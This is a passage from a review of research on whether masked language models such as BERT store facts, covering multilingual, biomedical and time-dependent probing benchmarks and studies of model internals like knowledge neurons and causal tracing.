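Kassner and colleagues then combined mBERT's answers across languages by choosing the most common one. This raised its score from 35.0% with English prompts to 41.1%, above the 38.5% of English BERT-base. The score also rose from 25.7% to 32.1% on LAMA-UHN, which leaves out questions with names that give away the answer, so such names can't explain the improvement. National defaults differ between languages and so tend to cancel out, while the same correct answer can appear in many languages. However, a widely shared default such as Microsoft would also be chosen.

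Jiang and colleagues found with X-FACTR that multilingual models recalled almost half of the facts in only one language. This could mean the models store many facts separately for each language, but lucky guesses would also tend to be correct in only one. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) found that mBERT stores some facts separately, shares others between languages and transfers some from one language to another, though transfer to languages with little training text is difficult.

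*Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, by Fierro and Søgaard, tests whether mBERT gives the same answer when a prompt is reworded in the same language. Their benchmark, mParaRel, has ParaRel's paraphrases in 46 languages. Five translation systems produced the templates, and native speakers of 11 languages reviewed half of them, rejecting 16% on average and correcting another 20%.

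In English, mBERT and BERT were equally consistent, at 53% when the prompt didn't end with a full stop. Across all the languages, mBERT averaged only 43%, as did the larger XLM-RoBERTa. mBERT was almost as consistent in Japanese as in English, at 52%, but it was often repeating the same wrong word. It gave the same correct answer to both wordings in only 10% of Japanese pairs, compared with 28% in English.

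### Whose facts are in the test?

LAMA's facts come from English Wikipedia, so translating them doesn't make the test equally fair to every language. *DLAMA* (Keleg and Magdy, 2023) examined 26 relations that involve people or places and found that 63.6% of LAMA's facts in these relations concerned 21 Western countries.

The religion questions show how the choice of facts can distort a comparison between languages. Islam is the correct answer to 53.7% of the English questions. mBERT scored 54.6% with Russian prompts and 23.1% with Arabic ones, but only 1.5% with English ones. The English template contains "the [Y] religion", where "Christian" fits better than the expected answer, "Christianity". Even after Keleg and Magdy merged such forms, mBERT's most common answer was Christianity in Armenian, Buddhism in Thai and Korean, and Hinduism in Tamil. In a language where its most common answer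 was Islam, mBERT would have scored well without any knowledge of the people in the test.

DLAMA takes facts directly from Wikidata, with up to 1,000 per relation from each group of countries, and accepts several correct answers. It gives priority to subjects with long Wikipedia articles in any of the relevant languages. The table gives P@1 in percent for models trained mainly on one language. Their answers again come from a list.

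| Model | Prompts | Non-Western group | Non-Western facts | Western facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arBERT | Arabic | Arab | 33.6 | 23.0 |
| BERT-base | English | Arab | 27.5 | 31.3 |
| KyKim | Korean | Asian | 22.1 | 19.5 |
| BERT-base | English | Asian | 38.3 | 31.9 |
| BETO | Spanish | South American | 16.0 | 26.5 |
| BERT-base | English | South American | 26.9 | 31.3 |

Keleg and Magdy conclude that the Arabic, English and Korean models tend to do better on facts from nearby cultures. The evidence is mixed, since BERT-base did better on Asian facts than on Western ones. mBERT did better on the Western facts in every comparison, whatever the prompt language.

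Some of the advantage on Western over Arab culture comes from a tendency to answer "English" by default. When tested on the original language of works, BERT-base scored 88.9% for Western works and 36.1% for Arab works, and it answered "English" for 44.6% of the Arab works.

The results for capitals, which had provided the best evidence of stored facts, are harder to interpret here. BERT-base named only 8 of 22 Arab capitals correctly, while arBERT got 21 right with Arabic prompts. But when the prompt gave the capital and left the country blank, BERT-base got 19 of 24 right. It must have associated most of these capitals with their countries, and may have failed in the other direction because many of the cities' names take several tokens.

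The accuracy of newer chat models can also depend on the language of the question. Kang and Kim (2025) found in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual* that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 78% of questions about Korea correctly in Korean but 68% in English translation.

### Can a fact move from English to Persian?

These comparisons can't show whether a model learned a fact in one language and recalled it in another, because its training text may have contained the fact in both. Oji and colleagues addressed this in 2026 by controlling the training text. They started with a 572-million-parameter next-word model trained on 187 billion tokens of English text and code. They then trained it further on up to 60.5 billion tokens of Persian, plus some English to limit forgetting.

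The researchers wrote 500 test facts, such as Albert Einstein's place of death, and removed information about them from the Persian text in different ways. For each fact, the model had to pick the right answer over four wrong ones in five templates written by a native speaker. In the random version, the wrong answers could be any others from the same relation. In the hard version, they were similar to the right answer, such as other large Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace.

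The table shows accuracy on Persian prompts in percent. Picking at random would score 20%.

| Persian training text | Hard candidates | Random candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Complete | 46.6 | 61.6 |
| Without sentences naming both subject and object | 40.0 | 54.2 |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4 | 42.4 |
| Subject named only in neutral filler sentences | 28.0 | 35.2 |
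| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2 | 61.4 |

Removing unrelated text made almost no difference, so the loss of information about the subjects must explain the drop to 32.4%. That score is 6.4 points higher than the score of the model with no Persian training, but by itself it is weak evidence of transfer. A model trained only on Persian scored 32.8% on the English version of the hard test, so guessing can produce a similar score.

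A better sign of transfer is that the model trained without Persian sentences about the subjects answered correctly in Persian for 39.9% of the facts it got right in English, compared with 24.4% of those it got wrong. For the model without any Persian training, the figures were 27.5% and 24.1%. Some of the first model's larger gap could come from using the same guessing strategy in both languages, but the hard candidates should limit that.

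Transfer also depended on how often the English text mentioned the subject. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions, transfer was close to chance. For those with 100,000 to 10 million, the model reproduced 46% to 51% of the facts it got right in English. Even for subjects with more than a million mentions, the share was far below the 82% reached with the complete Persian text.

Subjects from the Persian-speaking world had a median of only 284 English mentions, compared with 196,000 for globally famous ones. With hard candidates, 25.0% of the Persian-related facts transferred (out of only about 24), compared with 41.5% of the general ones. With random candidates, more of the Persian-related facts transferred, 55.2% compared with 48.7%. A Persian name is a useful clue when only one of the five cities is in Iran.

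### Biomedical facts

Most of the specialist benchmarks in Youssef and colleagues' survey are biomedical. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?*, built BioLAMA from 49,000 facts in three databases. In a typical prompt, the model has to fill in a symptom of hepatitis. They removed facts whose answer appears in the subject's name, but kept long answers, which average 4.5 tokens.

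They compared BERT with BioBERT, a BERT model trained further on biomedical papers, and Bio-LM, a RoBERTa-type model with its own biomedical vocabulary. The models had to fill several blanks without a list of answers to choose from. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a correct answer was the model's first choice or among its first five, averaged over the three databases.

| System | Manual prompt, first | Manual prompt, top five | OptiPrompt, first | OptiPrompt, top five |
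|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.9 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| BioBERT | 1.8 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 12.0 |
| Bio-LM | 5.7 | 14.0 | 7.3 | 18.5 |

A biomedical search tool put a correct answer first 5.2% of the time. Bio-LM with OptiPrompt did better on average, but stayed below the majority baseline on two of the three databases. On the third, Wikidata, Bio-LM scored 12.0% with manual prompts, about twice the baseline's 5.8%. OptiPrompt lowered that score to 10.6%, so its higher average doesn't show that it recovers facts better.

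Sung and colleagues also measured prompt bias, the correlation between each model's prompt-only predictions and its answers to the full prompts. It was above 0.6 for all the language models. Bio-LM listed headache or various kinds of pain as symptoms of very different diseases. As with general facts, the correlation doesn't show what led to any single answer.

They also replaced subjects with synonyms, such as "joint inflammation" for "arthritis". BERT's accuracy varied least, but BERT had the strongest prompt bias, so its predictions may not have depended on most subjects. Its accuracy was also too low to vary much.

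Existing methods for filling blanks answered less than 1% of the questions correctly on MedLAMA, a benchmark with 19 relations and 1,000 questions for each. Only 2.6% of its answers are single tokens, so the low scores could mean either that the models lack the knowledge or that filling several blanks is the wrong way to look for it. *Rewire-then-Probe* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tried another method on the same benchmark.

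Their method, Contrastive-Probe, first splits 10,000 sentences from biomedical papers in half and trains the model for under a minute to give the two halves of each sentence similar vectors. It then compares the vector of a prompt such as "Elvitegravir may prevent [MASK]" with those of all the candidate names, instead of using the output layer that predicts tokens. The hard questions in the table below exclude any whose wording resembles the answer.

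| Model | All questions, first | All questions, top ten | Hard questions, first | Hard questions, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.0 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| BioBERT | 3.3 | 15.5 | 2.1 | 12.6 |
| PubMedBERT | 5.7 | 24.3 | 4.5 | 21.7 |

BERT lost two thirds of its first-choice accuracy on the hard questions, while PubMedBERT, which was trained on biomedical text, lost about a fifth. Meng and colleagues argue that the knowledge comes from the original training, since different random sets of sentences gave similar results. Their argument is plausible, but the method picks the name most similar to the prompt, much as static word vectors did on LAMA, so these scores may partly reflect association.

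The answer key was also incomplete. A cell biologist checked 150 of PubMedBERT's predictions for 15 questions and judged 33 fully correct, while the database listed only 13. The sample was small and had only one judge, but it suggests that automatic scoring can considerably underestimate biomedical models.

### When the right answer depends on the year

A fact can also change after a model's training text was collected. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) built TempLAMA, a benchmark, from facts with start and end dates. The answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. TempLAMA has 50,310 such questions, covering nine relations and the years 2010 to 2020.

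They tested T5, a model that learned to restore hidden stretches of text but, unlike BERT, writes its answers word by word. They trained versions of it on news from 2010 to 2018, and added a few TempLAMA questions about other subjects to the training data to teach the format. The score is F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| T5 version | 2010–18 | 2019–20 |
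|---|---|---|
| No extra news, format training only | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| News without dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| A separate model for each year of news | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| News with the year in front | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The model trained without dates often gave the most newsworthy answer from the whole period. It named Theresa May as head of the British government in 2011, while the model trained with dates correctly named David Cameron. LAMA has no dates, so it can't distinguish an answer that was right in 2011 from one that became right later.

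None of the models predicted the facts that changed after training. Their scores for 2019–20 come from facts that stayed the same, and the dates mainly helped the model keep giving those answers. A lower score for later years therefore doesn't show that a model failed to learn from its training text, which couldn't have contained the new answers.

Default answers can also inflate scores on TempLAMA. According to *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (2023), the correct answer to 70.69% of its questions is the subject's most frequent one, so a model could get these right while ignoring the year. The T5 models scored far below that, so they often failed to give even the most frequent answer.

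*Dynamic Benchmarking of Masked Language Models on Temporal Concept Drift* (Margatina, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted TempLAMA for masked models. This version separates facts that are unchanged, updated, new or deleted between two dates, so a tester can distinguish outdated knowledge from missing knowledge. In an example from 2022, RoBERTa named British prime ministers who had served between 2010 and 2019. Those answers were out of date but may have been correct when its training text was written. The single-token rule is a particular problem here because it would remove 95% of the questions.

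Researchers still use TempLAMA. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found that blocking information from the year in the prompt made next-word models with 7 to 8 billion parameters do worse, at least on facts where their answers already changed correctly with the year.

### Facts or habits of wording?

The extensions support the criticism that models fall back on default answers. Those defaults depend on more than the template, since the country mBERT predicts most often changes with the language, and the undated T5 tends to name whoever was most in the news. The Persian experiment also confirms that names can raise a score when the wrong answers are easy to rule out.

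Despite these failures, arBERT's success with Arab capitals, Bio-LM's lead over the baseline on Wikidata and the partial transfer from English to Persian suggest that the models learned something about particular subjects, not only habits of wording. What they learned seems to depend heavily on the language and on how often the training text mentioned the subject. A low score in a new setting is good evidence of missing knowledge only if the training text contained the fact, the scoring can handle the answer's length, and the answer key is complete and from the right date.

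## What do studies of the model's internals add?

Studies of BERT's internals show in which layers an answer appears and which neurons raise its probability, but they haven't yet shown whether BERT recalls a fact or guesses it. The most direct attempt to tell the two apart used next-word models. A small classifier sorted their predictions into recall, shortcuts, guesswork and ordinary text with 73% to 78% accuracy, using only internal measurements. But the researchers had picked clear examples of each kind, and they left models like BERT to future work.

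### Why cloze prompts suit this work

A cloze prompt has one blank, and in LAMA the answer is a single token. A researcher who changes something inside the model can therefore measure the effect on that token's probability at the blank. This is much harder when a model generates free text, because it can word the same answer in many ways.

BERT-base is small enough to examine completely. Each of its 12 layers has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the sentence, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. The feed-forward networks have 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) took an average of 13 seconds to find the neurons that matter for one fact, using nine wordings of the prompt.

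### Which layers can answer?

BERT's output layer was trained only on vectors from the last layer, so Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020), in *BERTnesia*, trained a new output layer for each of BERT-base's 12 layers, using about two million tokens of Wikipedia text. They kept BERT's other parameters fixed and then ran LAMA on every layer.

Accuracy rose slowly at first and steeply after layer 8. Official languages became identifiable only in the last two layers. Scores roughly doubled in the last layer for about 15% of the T-REx relations, but were higher in an earlier layer for 7%. The table gives P@1 in percent. In the last column, a fact counts as correct if any layer ranked the right answer first.

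| Source | Last layer | Any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 10 | 15 |
| T-REx | 29 | 34 |
| ConceptNet | 15 | 21 |
| SQuAD | 13 | 20 |

For "Rocky Balboa was born in [MASK]", layer 10 ranked Philadelphia first, while the last layer ranked it 26th. Wallat and colleagues conclude that BERT contains more knowledge than its last layer shows. But BERT gets 12 chances at each fact in the last column, so some of the increase could come from guesses that change from layer to layer. The new output layers may also have learned which answers are common. Training them on a randomised BERT would show how much they contribute.

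Layer-by-layer tests are more clearly useful after fine-tuning. When Wallat and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer SQuAD questions, its T-REx score in the last layer fell from 29% to 6%, but at least one layer still produced the right answer for 15% of the facts. Fine-tuning BERT to rank search results lowered the last-layer score less, to 23%. A low LAMA score for a fine-tuned model can therefore mean that its last layer has adapted to another task. *BERTnesia* (Wallat 2021), an extended version of the study, reports that further training on filling blanks was the best way to add new facts.

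### Memorised idioms

Researchers need examples that the model can't have guessed to recognise recall inside it. Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, used idioms such as "make a mountain out of a molehill", whose last word is hard to predict from the others unless the model has seen the whole phrase. They excluded idioms like "raining cats and dogs", where one word suggests another, and kept 814.

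BERT-base completed 230 of the idioms correctly and BERT-large 305. Haviv and colleagues applied the output layer to the vector at [MASK] after every layer and recorded the rank and probability of the model's final answer. For the idioms that the models completed correctly, the answer first climbed to the top of the ranking while its probability stayed near zero. Its probability then rose sharply in the last few layers, to more than 60% on average. These two phases were much less distinct for other idioms and for ordinary Wikipedia text, where the final probability was about 20%.

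Classifiers that used these measurements separated memorised from other predictions with 77% to 85% accuracy across two BERT and two GPT-2 models. They did better than classifiers that used only the model's final output, so the earlier layers contain additional information. However, the "memorised" idioms were the ones a model got right, and the comparison doesn't include correct guesses, which are the cases that matter for LAMA.

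Haviv and colleagues also tested facts from LAMA-UHN, but only on GPT-2 medium. It answered 786 of 17,855 correctly, and these showed the same two phases. They warn that correct answers about facts are weaker evidence of recall than completed idioms, because factual prompts often contain clues to the answer.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues looked for individual neurons that express a fact. They started from the idea that a feed-forward network works like a memory with keys and values. Leaving out constant terms, its output for an input vector *h* is:

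$$\text{FFN}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} \text{gelu}(h \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each neuron *i* has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, both learned in training. The better *h* matches the key, the more active the neuron generally becomes, and the more of its value it adds to the output. The function gelu lets positive matches through and mostly suppresses negative ones. For example, if a neuron's key matches prompts about Ireland's capital, its value could make "Dublin" more likely.

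To find such neurons, Dai and colleagues gradually increased a neuron's activation from zero to its actual level $\bar{w}$ and added up the effects on the probability *P* of the correct answer:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

The derivative measures how strongly the probability of the correct answer responds to the neuron at each level of activation. For a single neuron, the formula simplifies to $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, which is how much that probability would fall if the neuron were off. If the probability is 55% with the neuron and 40% without it, the score is 0.15. In practice, the integral was approximated with 20 steps.

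A high-scoring neuron might help with grammar instead of the fact, so they added a filter:

1. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score at least a fifth as high as the best one.
2. Repeat this for ParaRel's other wordings of the same fact.
3. Keep only the neurons that appear for at least about 70% of the wordings. Adjust this threshold for each relation until its facts have between two and five neurons on average.

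"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports a search for the neurons that contribute most to BERT-base's predictions of 27,738 facts. It found an average of 4.1 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. The researchers adjusted the threshold to produce a small number, so the count isn't a discovery about BERT. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts from the same relation shared 1.2 neurons on average, compared with 0.1 for two facts from different relations.

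Turning off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. The same changes to the most active neurons shifted it by less than 2%. These results confirm that the search works, but they are weak evidence that the neurons store facts, because Dai and colleagues selected the neurons for their effect on this probability. The search also scores neurons by their effect on the correct answer's probability even when BERT ranks another answer first, so it can find "knowledge neurons" for a fact that BERT gets wrong.

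Texts from the web provide a more independent test. The neurons' average activation was 0.49 in texts that named both the subject and the object, with the object masked, and 0.02 in texts chosen for naming the subject, with random words masked. The neurons for Ireland's capital had an activation of 5.8 for a sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland", but 1.3 for one calling it Ireland's most iconic destination. Both sentences name Dublin and Ireland, so co-occurrence alone can't explain the difference. But the neurons might respond to the word "capital" with any country, which sentences about France's capital could test.

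Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the neurons' values. They subtracted the old answer's word vector and added eight times the new answer's. This changed BERT's answer in 48.5% of cases and produced the intended one in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed the answer in 4.7% of cases and never produced the intended one. The neurons must therefore be active for these prompts. But because the edit inserts the new answer directly, it doesn't show that the neurons stored the old one.

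### The same method finds grammar

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to grammar. They used sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that horses" would be wrong, and searched BERT for neurons that help it choose the right word before the noun. They found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones. The plural neuron passed the filter for every noun they paired with "these" or "those".

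Turning off the plural neuron also lowered the probability of words that the search hadn't included, such as "several" and "both". It lowered the probability of "scattered" too, although "scattered rioting" is correct English. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar. The grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the neurons for facts, and both types met the method's criteria about equally well. But turning them off reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a correct and an incorrect word.

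"What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?" argues that feed-forward networks store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. It supports this with edits to next-word models, made with a method called ROME. After an edit changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada".

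Finding neurons for grammar doesn't rule out neurons for facts, since BERT could store both in the same layers. The small effect on BERT's choices doesn't show that the information is absent, because the information could be spread over many more neurons than the method selects. The failed reversal shows that the edit didn't produce a coherent belief about Canada, but recalling facts about a specific entity doesn't require one, and a model could store the two directions of a fact separately.

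The grammar result is more damaging to Dai and colleagues' filter, which keeps whatever the prompts have in common. The prompts in Niu and colleagues' test shared grammatical number. Rewordings of a question about Jean Marais's native language all contain his name and have the same answer, so a neuron that links "Jean" with "French" would pass the filter as easily as one that stores a fact about him. Searching for knowledge neurons using prompts with invented names would show how often this happens.

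*One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) makes the filter stricter by looking for neurons in large models that contribute to the same fact in several languages. Such neurons can't depend on one language's phrasing, but they could still reflect an association between two names.

### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

Saynova and colleagues compared what happened inside GPT-2 XL and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 during four kinds of prediction. Three kinds probably came from recall, shortcuts such as name-based guessing, and unstable guesswork, respectively. The fourth consisted of predictions of ordinary words in Wikipedia sentences. The shortcut examples were about invented people and places, so they had no correct answer.

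Their main method was causal tracing, which Kevin Meng, David Bau and others introduced in 2022. The researcher adds random noise to the subject's input vectors, which usually makes the original answer less likely, then restores one internal vector at a time to its original value and checks how much of the lost probability returns. In a separate experiment, Saynova and colleagues blocked the last position in the prompt from attending to the subject. A next-word model makes its prediction at that position. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL.

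| Kind of prediction | Example | Where restoring helped most | Largest drop in probability when blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Thomas Ong is a citizen of: Singapore | Subject's last token, middle feed-forward layers | about 80% |
| Shortcut | Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of: Ukraine | No single place | little or none |
| Guesswork | Joseph Clay was originally from: Ohio | Last position, late layers | about 40% |
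| Ordinary text | Walker added an immense amount of material to the: book | Last position, late layers | about 7% |

Earlier studies had examined correct answers together and concluded that middle feed-forward layers recall facts. Saynova and colleagues found the same overall pattern in a mixture of predictions, only a third of which were recall. An average over many correct answers can therefore look like recall even if the model produced most of them another way.

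The result for shortcuts combines two opposite effects. Blocking attention to the subject slightly lowered the probability of guesses based on people's names but raised the probability of answers suggested by the template. The increase makes sense because template-based answers don't need the subject. It is less clear why name-based guesses depended so little on the subject, and Saynova and colleagues say this needs further analysis.

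They also trained the small classifier on the tracing results. For GPT-2 XL, it labelled 225 of 1,000 test predictions as recall, of which 180 were recall and 28 were shortcuts. That is far better than chance, but the classifier may partly detect whether the name appeared in the model's training data, because the recall examples were about fairly well-known subjects and the shortcut examples were about invented ones. The sets also leave out the hardest cases, such as Jean Marais, where a model could get the answer either by recall or from the name itself. In the tracing results, the last position mattered more for low-probability predictions.

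The locations don't necessarily apply to BERT. In Saynova and colleagues' prompts, the subject comes first, so a next-word model processes it before seeing the relation. BERT can use the relation when processing the subject, and it predicts at [MASK] instead of at the end of the prompt. The approach could still be adapted by building the same sets for BERT and tracing its predictions at [MASK].

### Lookup in masked diffusion models

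Like BERT, masked diffusion language models learn to restore hidden tokens from the words on both sides, but the share of hidden tokens varies from almost none to almost all instead of staying at 15%, as it does in BERT. This lets them write text by starting with a row of masks and filling it in over several steps. LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, the two that researchers have examined most closely for factual knowledge, have about 70 times as many parameters as BERT-base.

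Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, adapted causal tracing to these models by using masks instead of noise. The clean prompt hides only the object, as in LAMA, and the corrupted prompt hides the subject too. They ran the model on the corrupted prompt, restored a vector *h* from the clean run, and calculated how much of the lost probability came back:

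$$\text{IE} = \frac{P(o \mid x_{\text{corrupted}}, h \leftarrow h_{\text{clean}}) - P(o \mid x_{\text{corrupted}})}{P(o \mid x_{\text{clean}}) - P(o \mid x_{\text{corrupted}})}$$

If the correct object *o* has a probability of 60% with the clean prompt, 10% with the corrupted one and 50% after restoration, the indirect effect (IE) is 0.8. The table shows the results of restoring different parts of LLaDA-8B at the subject's position.

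| Restored part | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| Attention in the first layer | 0.24 |
| Feed-forward networks in the next eight layers | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.94 |

Guo and colleagues then limited what the subject's tokens could attend to in the first layer. Attention to the words expressing the relation was enough to preserve 84% of that layer's effect. They infer that the first layer adds the relation's wording to the subject's vector, and that the next feed-forward layers use the combined vector to look up the fact. Information about the answer stays at the subject's position for most of the network and moves to [MASK] only around layers 25 to 28. When the prompt gave the object and hid the subject, the same process took place at the object's position.

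Dream-7B gave similar results. Park and Jo (2026) note in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* that it started from Qwen, a next-word model, although Guo and colleagues describe it as independently trained. Park and Jo also found an important early feed-forward site at the subject's last token, both in the two diffusion models and in two next-word models. The exact layers seem to depend on the method. In *TimeROME-DLM*, Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) used noise and only eight facts, and found the largest effects in LLaDA-8B between layers 8 and 19.

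The BERT studies by Wallat and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues found most of the factual information in the upper layers, but they examined only the vector at [MASK]. If BERT works like LLaDA-8B, it may look up the fact earlier, at the subject's position, and the upper layers may only pass the answer on. Guo and colleagues' method would be easy to run on BERT because it needs only masks.

The early mixing of subject and relation could also help explain why wording matters so much. In these models, "capital" and "governmental seat" would produce different vectors for Uganda, and one may fail to retrieve a fact that the other retrieves. Guo and colleagues' editing results are consistent with this. When they fitted an edit to a single wording, 54% of paraphrased prompts in LLaDA-8B favoured the new answer. When they also fitted it to versions with parts of the relation masked, this rose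 to 68%. An edit in one direction had almost no effect on questions in the reverse direction, which agrees with Niu and colleagues' results for GPT-2 XL.

### Can internal evidence separate recall from guessing?

Tracing can identify answers that don't depend on the subject. But masking the subject and checking whether the answer changes does much the same without examining the model's internals.

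Name-based guesses are harder to identify because they depend on the subject, as memories do. Masking "Jean Marais" would remove both the clue in "Jean" and anything the model had learned about the actor, and restoring the subject's vectors would bring both back. Guo and colleagues' trace would therefore probably show a large effect at the subject's position whether the model guessed the answer or remembered it. They didn't sort their facts by how easy each was to guess, so their results show where in the network the answer comes from but not whether it is a memory.

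Researchers need to test any internal sign of recall on answers whose origin is known. Idioms and invented names provide some such answers, but they also differ from real facts in other ways. Changing the training text would allow a fairer comparison. Oji and colleagues did this, but compared only the models' answers, not their internals. Researchers could train two copies of a BERT-sized model on texts that differ only in whether they state where certain people were born. Both copies would be equally familiar with the names, so an internal pattern found only in the copy trained on the birthplaces would be much better evidence of recall.
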